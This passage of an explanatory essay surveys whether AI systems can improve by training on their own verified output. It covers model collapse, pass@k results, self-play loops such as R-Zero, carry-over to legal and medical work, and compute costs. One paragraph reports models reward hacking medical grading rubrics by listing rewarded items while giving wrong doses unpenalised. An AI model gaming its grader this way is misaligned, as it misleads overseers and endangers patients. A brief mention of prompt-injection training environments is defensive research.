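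Yi and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. The verifier had learned from 60,000 real images. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, the generator reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 reached by a generator trained on all 60,000. In effect, the retraining passed on some of what the verifier had learned from 120 times as much real data. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

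If the verifier is a fixed model judge, the theorem is a good reason to expect the loop to stall at the judge's own errors, though it was proved for linear regression and is only a guide to what language models will do. A proof checker, by contrast, accepts every valid proof, including proofs that nobody has found. A model that converged on everything the checker accepts could prove anything provable in the checker's formal system. Even Zenil's early version exempted cases where a formal, executable environment determines what is true. The collapse theorems therefore do not show that a data loop in mathematics must level off.

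Yi's and Feng's theorems don't show that a model trained on verified output will keep improving. Yi's assumes that enough outputs pass the verifier in every round, and Feng's assumes unlimited data. A real training loop can run out of problems that the model sometimes solves, and then even a perfect verifier will have no correct outputs to accept.

The collapse results still apply to anything a verifier doesn't check. If it checks only whether the answer is 571, it accepts subtracting multiples and counting in blocks of 21 equally, and the rarer method can vanish by chance just as it would in an unchecked loop. Selection can speed up this loss. Yi's team cites work by Ferbach and colleagues in which repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring outputs raises the average score but eventually reduces diversity. Developers can slow the loss by keeping correct solutions from earlier rounds in the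 training data, so that a method missing from one round's sample can still reach the next model.

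## Whether repeated rounds add new ability

Even a perfect verifier can only select from what a model produces. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, training on that success may let it solve the problem every time. This gain in reliability differs from a new ability, which would let a successor solve problems its predecessor could never solve. If repeated rounds only improve reliability, progress should stall once the model consistently does everything it could already do occasionally.

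### Better at one attempt, worse at 256

Researchers try to tell these gains apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 is a rough measure of what the model can do at all.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's success rate on moderately hard problems while lowering it on very hard ones. Suppose a test is split evenly between the two kinds, and a base model solves the moderately hard problems on 20% of attempts and the very hard ones on 1%. RL might raise the 20% to 80% but cut the 1% to 0.1%, because the habits that work on the moderately hard problems crowd out the unusual approaches that the very hard ones need.

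| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 40.1% |
| 8 | 45.5% | 50.4% |
| 64 | 73.7% | 53.1% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 61.3% |

The trained model is almost four times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 11 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. After 450 training steps, pass@1 on those problems had risen from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 had fallen from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 similar problems kept out of training, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The last 150 steps added nine points to pass@1 on the training problems but only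 about one on the new ones, which means that much of the late gain did not carry over even to similar problems.

They also compared which problems the models solved. Of 30 problems from a 2024 American school competition, the base model solved 23. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original model solved all but one of those.

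With hundreds of attempts, a model could reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. Programming tests, which a model can hardly pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

Pass@256 did not always fall. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, three ended slightly above the base model on the 821 new problems and all six did on an easier test, though never by more than 1.2 points. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions clearly raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts. The limit therefore seems to come from training a model only on its own successes, not from the size of the network.

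### Problems that give no signal

Part of the explanation is how GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, turns rewards into training. It samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the successful solutions more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

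Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to teach models to solve such problems. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find those at the edge of its ability. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions to ten problems the model could barely solve and ten just beyond its ability. The model briefly imitated these solutions before returning to ordinary RL. After three rounds of this, average pass@256 across five models and three mathematics tests was 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RL left it 0.5 points below. A small amount of outside help thus produced a large improvement, but a closed data loop has no teacher to provide that help.

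### Can both sides be right?

Liu and colleagues (2025), however, reported in *ProRL* that longer training with RL alone can take a model beyond its base model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, summarises this side's argument that RL can guide a model to really new solutions when the tasks are unfamiliar and training is long enough. This doesn't directly contradict Yue's experiments, which were fairly short. Yue's team left open whether much more training would eventually overtake the base model.

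A total can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model began to solve some problems that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower it.

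This is consistent with the GRPO calculation, in which the model learns nothing from a group of eight failures. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time still produces eight failures in a row 92% of the time, so a later group of attempts may well contain a success. If this account is right, some of the decline that Yue measured comes from practising problems the model can already solve, and developers could avoid that part by dropping them.

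*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how greater reliability can turn into new ability. On a long problem, the chances of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets 70% of steps right completes a 40-step solution about once in 1.6 million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it completes the long solution 13% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it could not complete the whole solution.

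Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as new. According to the survey, one formal argument shows that this kind of training cannot progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. That condition is hard to meet, because a language model usually gives even very strange text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random words would eventually form a correct solution. If a solution turns up once in 1.6 million attempts, the base model can produce it in theory, but a developer limited to 256 attempts would call it a new ability.

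Researchers can interpret the same kind of result in opposite ways. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that RL raised pass@1 from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the pass@256 result as proof that the model already had the knowledge before RL. By Yue's test, the same result is slight evidence that RL added ability, because the trained model solved more problems than the base model when both had 256 attempts per problem. Their better evidence comes from planting mistakes in worked solutions and training simple detectors to find them from the model's internal activity. The detectors worked about equally well at all 13 stages of training examined, so RL had apparently not made the model's internal representation of mistakes any clearer.

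The improvement in AlphaProof, the theorem-proving system described earlier, is harder to explain by greater reliability alone, because its final network did better with a short search than earlier versions did with a much longer one. AlphaProof also had far more practice problems than the models in Yue's experiments.

### Sharpening without an outside check

The training runs above used answer keys or software tests. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that a model with no outside information can gain easier access to knowledge it already has. They call this sharpening, which means training a model to favour the responses it rates most highly itself. The simplest rating is the probability the model gives to the whole response.

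A model can miss its most probable response because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it starts a solution with "Subtract" 60% of the time and with "Count" 40% of the time. After "Subtract" it chooses evenly among six ways to continue, so each of those complete solutions has a probability of 10%. After "Count" it always continues the same way, so that solution has a probability of 40%. If the model always picks the most probable next word, it starts with "Subtract" and misses the 40% solution. Sampling many complete solutions and comparing their probabilities would find it, and a successor trained on the result could then write it without this search. In tests with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often gave better answers than choosing the most probable word at each step.

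The mathematics also shows how this can go wrong. In the RL version of sharpening, if a response had probability p before training, its ideal new probability is proportional to p^(1 + 1/β). Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. If β is 1, training squares every probability and rescales them to add up to 1.

In the counting problem from earlier sections, five of the eight solutions gave 524, two gave the right answer, 571, and one gave another answer. If each answer counts as a single response with these frequencies, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the share of 524 from 62.5% to 83.3% and lowers the share of 571 from 25% to 13.3%. A second round of squaring raises 524 to 97.4% and lowers 571 to 2.5%, so the model becomes more consistent but less accurate. Sharpening helps only where the model's most probable responses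 tend to be right.

The theory also depends on coverage, the probability that the base model gives to good responses. The paper proves that training on the highest-rated samples works when coverage is sufficient, and that RL needs less coverage if it deliberately explores unusual responses. But exploration only helps the model find the response it rates highest, and doesn't correct the ratings themselves.

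### The gap between generating and verifying

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model can gain from its own judgement. It defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after the model has filtered them, minus their accuracy before. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and the model accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 57% and the gap is 17 points. If a successor then reproduces only the kept answers and accepts them all again, the gap is zero and another round would not raise accuracy.

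Song and colleagues ran this kind of loop on school mathematics problems with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 billion to 72 billion weights. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Over the rounds, the smallest model solved more problems when given a few attempts but fewer when given many. Yue found the same trade-off with an answer key. Some of the early improvement in the two smaller models came from learning to put answers in the required format.

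The size of the gap also varied by task. On trivia questions, a Qwen-2 model with 72 billion weights was right 41% of the time, and filtering its own answers changed this by less than a percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. Small sudoku puzzles should be much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models could check them well enough to benefit. Filtering raised the 72-billion model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, while smaller versions gained essentially nothing.

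### Four rounds of R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop that needs no outside problems or answers. One copy of a base model, the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another copy, the solver, answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer serves as the answer key. If p is the share of answers that match the key, the challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repeating itself. The reward is highest when half the answers match, which the researchers take as a sign that the question is difficult but manageable. The solver then trains on questions where three to seven of the ten answers matched.

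The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests for Qwen3 models of three sizes. The last column gives the share of the largest model's self-made answer keys that Google's Gemini judged correct.

| Round | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Correct keys (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
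| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

The first round produced about 84% of the largest model's total gain. The next two rounds together added one point, and the fourth lowered the score by more than one point.

In a separate check that used GPT-4o's answers as the true ones, the keys were 79%, 69% and 63% accurate in the first three rounds. The two checks gave different levels of accuracy, but both showed a decline. The majority was wrong more often as the questions got harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

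Wrong keys don't explain the timing of the decline. The smallest model peaked in the first round, when 70.6% of its keys were right, while the largest kept improving until the third, when fewer than half were right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the errors were not the main cause and suggest that a loss of variety, as in model collapse, may have contributed.

### Loops that last longer

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended R-Zero to ten rounds on the 4-billion-parameter model. By their scoring, the model started at 46.2, peaked at 49.1 in round three and ended at 34.6.

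They traced much of the damage to the questions. In round one, 76.5% of the challenger's questions were valid, meaning they had no missing conditions or contradictions. By round five, only 39.5% were valid, as were only 27.6% of the questions that passed R-Zero's filter. The filter probably favoured invalid questions because the solver gives inconsistent answers to them, as it does to hard questions. The challenger also kept writing the same few exercises in different words. The five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in round one and 69% in round five.

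To test whether invalid questions hurt performance, the researchers trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same questions with those 507 repaired. The first scored 46.5 and the second 49.9.

Their own system, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions. The challenger then earns rewards only for questions that the solver considers valid and that differ in substance from others in the batch. In ten rounds R-Quest never fell below R-Zero's best score, and its highest score, 51.9, came in the last round. The solver also became better at spotting invalid questions as it trained. When the researchers froze the judge of validity, the best score over five rounds was 49.9, compared with 51.6 for the full system. This is modest evidence that a verifier can improve along with the loop.

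R-Quest is better evidence against collapse than for continued growth, since the second five rounds raised its best score by only 0.3 points. It also had outside help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, which labelled the questions first used to teach the solver to recognise invalid ones. R-Quest kept mixing some of these questions into later training.

Other systems also add outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human-written problems into the solver's training. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model starts with a small share of correctly labelled problems, then labels others itself and moves on to harder ones. Its labels became more accurate over three rounds, while R-Zero's became less accurate.

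### Method, data or model size

A loop can level off because of its method, its supply of problems or the size of its model. R-Quest avoided collapse with the same 4-billion-parameter model that R-Zero used, so R-Zero's collapse came mainly from its method.

In *RemoteZero* (2026), the supply of problems seems to have limited improvement. The model trained for six rounds on a fixed set of geographical reasoning problems. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, by which time progress had nearly stopped. When the researchers repeatedly doubled the amount of data instead, accuracy kept rising. But they took the extra problems from an existing dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could have written equally useful ones itself.

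The evidence is mixed on whether larger models keep improving for more rounds. With R-Zero, the largest of the three models in the table peaked later than the smaller ones. In Song's loop, models with up to 72 billion weights stopped improving after about as many rounds as one with 7 billion. Size does affect the starting score. Before any rounds, an 8-billion model scored 48.6 on R-Zero's tests, about the same as the 4-billion model at its peak, so three rounds raised the score roughly as much as doubling the model's size. R-Quest's scores levelled off near 52, which could be due to its method, its questions or its small model, and nobody has yet run its ten rounds on a much larger one.

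### The open problems of autumn 2026

These experiments used small models and few rounds, while the leading companies' models now work far beyond school mathematics. In October 2026, an AI system from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result had a machine-checked proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm with no human input.

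In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and the main result has a proof in Lean.

These results show that language models can find solutions that people have not. Nobody had solved either problem, so the models could not have copied a solution from their training data.

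These proofs do not settle whether RL creates abilities or sharpens existing ones. A proof of a new theorem may be a very long chain of steps, each of which the base model could sometimes take. To test this, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools and a very large number of attempts, and people outside the companies cannot do that with an internal model. But if sharpening alone produced these proofs, its limit is much higher than the word "sharpening" suggests.

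The proofs also don't show how much the data loop contributed. A model could have found them because it trained on its predecessors' verified solutions, because it started from a better base model, or because it searched for longer on the problem. Claude found its core algorithm without human input, but that doesn't reveal how Anthropic trained Claude. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can observe self-improvement inside the leading companies only through what those companies publish.

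## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work

The proofs of autumn 2026 came from mathematics, where a program can check every step. Programs can't check nursing, management or most legal work this way. If training on mathematics and code also makes models better at these jobs, AI systems that keep generating better training data for their successors could lead to systems that surpass people at almost everything. If it doesn't, the same process could produce a model that proves famous conjectures but gives mediocre legal advice.

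### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues call an ability narrow if it helps to improve AI algorithms and broad if it adds to economic output. Better algorithms can strengthen both kinds of ability, but only narrow abilities lead to even better algorithms. This feedback loop can therefore speed up while broad abilities barely improve.

Growth in broad capability can slow even while algorithmic progress speeds up. Suppose the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in 12 months, then in nine, then in six, and that these doublings raise broad capability by 24%, 12% and 6%. Broad capability then grows by about 2% a month during the first doubling, 1.3% during the second and 1% during the third.

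The economists' condition depends on the pass-through, the percentage rise in broad capability from a 1% rise in efficiency. Algorithmic progress accelerates if r, the strength of its feedback, is above 1. Broad capability accelerates only if the sum of r and the pass-through's elasticity (its percentage change for each 1% rise in efficiency) is above 1. If r is 1.2 and the pass-through shrinks by 0.1% for each 1% rise in efficiency, the sum is 1.1 and both accelerate. If the pass-through shrinks by 0.3% instead, the sum is 0.9, and broad progress slows while algorithmic progress still accelerates.

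Cunningham's team finds it plausible that gains could stay confined to checkable tasks, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while other practical work may lack data. They also call the clean division between the two kinds of work a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and programming, and could eventually extend to work that is harder to check.

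### Training on one subject and testing on others

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. Fourteen had trained on mathematics, code or both. Across 16 tests, accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

One of the models was the coding model with 7 billion weights from *Absolute Zero*, which trained on puzzles it wrote itself. It gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on everything else. *Absolute Zero* had reported a gain of about 15 points in mathematics for a model of this kind. Both results could be right, because Hu's 23-point loss also covers law, medicine and finance, and counts tests with more questions more heavily.

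The 18 models differed in many ways besides the subjects they were trained on, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model under identical settings. Each copy was trained on 40,000 problems from just one area, either mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy subjects helped with mathematics and code but carried over poorly from one such subject to another.

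*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. RL on ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RL on mathematics problems with a verifier. Open-ended work kept improving only with a reward model, and soon levelled off with a verifier regardless of which requests were used. Since training on chat helped with mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, these short runs probably brought out skills the model already had. Longer runs that teach new skills might carry over differently.

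The training method matters as well as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 14-billion-weight base model on mathematics alone. They trained one copy using RL with an answer key, and another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions that reached the right answer.

| Tests | Base model | After RL | After imitation |
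|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Planning (1 test) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Science, code and medicine (3 tests) | 36.6 | 46.2 | 37.5 |
| Conversation, common sense and instructions (4 tests) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

RL on mathematics raised the average score in every group. The jump in planning probably overstates the benefit, because the base model's score of 10.7% may partly reflect failures to answer in the required format. Instruction following, which many jobs need, hardly improved, rising from 69.2% to 70.0%.

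The copy trained by imitation learned almost as much mathematics but lost more than half its score on everyday language tasks. Data loops that train each successor on stored solutions could cause similar losses. Huan and colleagues suspect that the loss comes from imitating text unlike the model's own, so it may be smaller when a model learns from its own solutions.

Mathematics may still be one of the better subjects to train on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the minimum accuracy that theory guarantees for a model trained on one subject and tested on another. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in all the other subjects, including by 25.9 points in general reasoning. Training on database queries lowered it for mathematics.

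Training on a narrow set of tasks can also teach models habits that fail on other tasks. In *Gym-V* (2026), which uses tasks with images, training on geometry helped least with other tasks and made models worse at some of them. The largest drops in performance came when a model learned a default strategy that worked in training but was wrong for the new task. Training on one multi-turn game rarely helped with another.

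### Written criteria in place of an answer key

Developers can train a model directly on legal or medical work, without waiting for skills to carry over from other tasks, if experts list what a good answer should contain and another model scores each attempt against the list.

The largest gain reported for this approach in law comes from Mercor, a company that sells the lists. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, describes how lawyers from leading firms write scenarios based on their own cases. They outline the emails and files a case would involve, and AI helps to fill them in. The model then has to work out, for example, an oil-tanker company's maximum liability. After the model GLM 4.7 was trained on 1,800 professional tasks, using about $500,000 of compute, its corporate law score rose from 4.7% to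 26.6%.

Foody says that the gains also carried over to two other sets of professional tasks. This is encouraging, but the law score is still low, and the new tests are more similar to the training tasks than law is to mathematics.

In medicine, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents models exploiting the lists of criteria used to grade them. About 90% of the criteria in its training runs rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% for leaving something out. An answer might earn points for mentioning fever, dehydration and when to call a doctor, but lose none for giving a wrong dose. The researchers then scored the same models on HealthBench, a separate medical test in which 22.5% of the criteria concern things to leave out, and found the same patterns in weaker form. Adding penalties for bad content may therefore reduce the problem, but the experiment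 doesn't show that it would eliminate it.

### Who makes the practice tasks

Besides a list of criteria, an RL environment needs something for the model to act on, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and an instruction, such as "show revenue by region". Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them, report that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A very complex programming task can cost $20,000. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, a working copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the cost of a faithful copy of a product like Slack, the office messaging program, at around $300,000.

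Laboratories can reuse the copied programs for later models, but they need new, harder tasks as the models improve. Buyers want tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time, and may drop a task once the model succeeds on about 70% of attempts. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, and Foody says that some leading laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, those tasks would cost $100 million a month.

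Much of the money pays for expert time. Foody says Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter, the equivalent of roughly 5,000 people working full time. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he describes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. Designing them takes experts in such attacks, and there are "only so many" of the best to hire. He warns that building environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

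Foody argues that models can't simply take over writing the criteria, because a model asked to write criteria for its own mistakes might get half of them wrong, which is too unreliable to train on. He makes exceptions for mathematics, some code, and cyber defence, where an attacking model can test a defending one. A weaker model can also learn from tasks written by a stronger one, but that doesn't help the strongest model improve.

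McIntyre and Foody sell expert-made tasks, so they have a financial interest in this conclusion. But Barber and Denain heard similar complaints from buyers. One laboratory researcher said that many suppliers use AI to copy a website, and that the copy has too many bugs to be useful for training. Several interviewees found managing the experts and checking their work harder than hiring them.

### Environments built by AI

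AI already builds environments in areas where a computer can run the whole task. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Scale-SWE, a system in which one AI agent sets up a software project, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement. In another system, CLI-Gym, agents break a working computer setup to create a repair task.

AI systems can produce training tasks cheaply even though many attempts fail. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), they created about 200 candidate tasks to get 100 that passed verification, using up to 2.9 million tokens in total, or about 29,000 per usable task. This costs far less than the $200 to $2,000 people charge per task.

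Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further in *SPADE*, training a model to design its own environments. In one role, the model writes a small program with a challenge and the rules for scoring it, along with a hint. In the other role, it attempts the challenge with and without the hint. The designer's reward is the difference between the two scores. If the model succeeds 30% of the time without the hint and 80% with it, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero if the challenge is impossible, since the hint doesn't help, or if the model can already solve it alone.

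With a model of 30 billion weights, this method beat the best fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning that the model had not trained on. But the designer worked well only when it could draw on documents from a large collection of pretraining text, so the loop still depended on outside material even though it generated its own challenges.

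Other projects assemble environments from reusable parts. In *LegoEnv* (2026), training on such environments improved a 27-billion-weight model by 7.2%. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), fixed rules, rather than people or language models, generated articles about fictional worlds, and models that practised searching them became better at searching for real information. Mechanize, another seller of environments, forecasts in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that laboratories will move away from tasks generated by rules and towards full-time experts. The *PhantomEnvironments* result counts against that forecast.

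However, a fact-finding task has a definite answer whether the world it is set in is real or invented. These projects show that AI can greatly enlarge the supply of checkable tasks, but they don't yet show that it can write the list of criteria a lawyer or doctor would.

### Learning from as little as a person does

In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson accepts that trained networks generalise badly but expects learning methods to generalise well, so his argument doesn't depend on any of these skills carrying over. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method worked for both games. The network design behind today's language models was developed for text and also works for images, sound and robots. Human brains evolved for hunting but can also learn string theory.

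The relevant quantity is sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, about 50,000 to a million times as many.

Patel argues that larger models won't close this gap. In a standard formula for the prediction error of language models, one term shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as the amount of data grows. An infinitely large model would remove only the first term, so it would still need about a tenth as much data as today's models to reach the same error.

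Davidson answers that AI could find a different method once it is better than people at AI research. It could develop candidate methods on mathematics and code, test whether they also learn to use accounting software or play an online game, and keep the ones that do. A method that passed these tests would need only modest data from each real job. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the software explosion.

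He concedes that companies may refuse to share their data and that he isn't sure training from scratch will ever match human efficiency. He adds that skills from RL still carry over poorly, so developers may have to build data for most parts of an AI researcher's job before AI can do that job.

The strongest support for the argument is that a single person can master very different kinds of work from little data. AlphaZero is weaker support because chess and Go both have exact rules and perfect scoring, which most jobs lack.

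### Work that has left no record

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, objects in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that using data more efficiently can't help where there are no data. For most jobs, he finds plenty of writing about the work but no record of anyone doing it. He compares learning from such writing to learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. Code is the exception because the text is the work itself.

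Reed applies the same objection to AI research. He told Transformer that the job includes judging which experiments are worthwhile, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips. Much of the knowledge needed exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained each step, he would expect months of recording and a failed first attempt. Many such delays could lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

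Reed thinks simulation doesn't solve this, because an AI in a data centre can't tell whether its simulation is right. He notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, the test built from real software problems. Some information also doesn't exist until someone acts. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until a company offers it. For the same reason, Reed doubts that AI could recognise an excellent learning method without testing it on a wide range of real problems.

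This gap in Davidson's plan may not be large, because Davidson also wants to test on some real tasks, and AI companies can already observe their own research and the work customers give their models. The two mainly disagree about how much real experience the search for a method needs, and whether collecting it takes months or years.

Patel describes a slower route that needs no new learning method. At least hundreds of experts must write examples and criteria for each skill, but a company pays for this work once and then sells the skill in billions of sessions. Broad capability could grow this way for years, one field at a time, at a pace set by spending on experts. That would make AI steadily more useful without runaway growth in general intelligence.

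Sceptics often cite self-driving cars. Transformer reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that these cars developed along a similar path to AlphaZero but took decades, while AlphaZero took hours. Safety and practical limits determine how quickly a car can learn from each attempt. Davidson's side can reply that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so the slowness may come from the learning method rather than from these limits.

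A better method would remove only part of the delay. Suppose a new system learned to drive in 20 hours. To show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one serious accident per million miles, it would still have to drive about three million miles without one. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, could do that in a month, but a major change to the system could require starting again.

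## What each round costs in compute

An AI system that generates training data in mathematics or programming uses compute for every attempt, including the ones the verifier rejects, but it doesn't have to collect data in the physical world, as a fleet of test cars does.

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each of one million problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 640 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight in use. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, the round takes about 1.3 × 10²³ operations before any training. A chip that sustains 300 trillion operations a second would need about 119,000 hours. A thousand such chips would finish in about five days and, at $2 an hour each, would cost about $240,000.

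That is little compute for a leading company. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that pretraining a model like OpenAI's o3 takes roughly 10²⁵ operations, nearly 80 times as much.

Training the successor to imitate one solution per problem adds about 5% to the compute used for generation. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as generation, but those solutions total just 10 billion tokens. RL that trains on all 64 attempts brings the round to four times the compute of generation alone. Checking the attempts can also take a lot of compute. Comparing an answer with a key takes almost none, but a judge as large as the model, which reads each attempt and then reasons for another 10,000 tokens, uses twice as much as generating the attempts did. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) therefore counts checking as part of the training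 budget.

### Harder problems cost more

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a correct answer takes 1/p attempts on average. If the success rate falls to a tenth of its earlier value, each correct answer therefore takes ten times as much compute. The table uses the same model and chip prices as before.

| Success rate | Attempts per correct answer | Operations for a million correct answers | Chip cost |
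|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 × 10²² | $37,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 × 10²³ | $370,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 × 10²⁴ | $3.7 million |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $37 million |

At a success rate of 0.01%, generating a million correct answers takes about twice the compute that Ord gives for pretraining. Harder problems may also need longer solutions, and an attempt ten times as long takes at least ten times as much compute.

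The best way to reduce the compute needed is to have the model learn from easier problems first. If that raises its success rate on a hard problem from 0.01% to 1%, each correct answer takes a hundredth as much compute. Rounds will need more and more compute if the problems get harder faster than the model improves.

Making more attempts at the same problems helps only up to a point. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 hours of chip time to find how best to divide a fixed RL budget between attempts per problem, problems per step and training steps. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off, and 2,048 attempts were no better than 512. On problems that the starting model solved at most about 6% of the time, many attempts were essential for finding the rare correct answers, but the benefit ran out at a smaller number.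 The researchers expect this levelling-off whenever the starting model and the set of problems stay fixed, but a data loop can change both between rounds.

### Training compared with a longer search

Training uses compute once, but a longer search uses extra compute every time the model answers a question. The data loop saves compute if training can replace enough of that search.

Ord cites an estimate from Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) that, in board games, 100 times more training brings the same improvement as 1,000 times more search.

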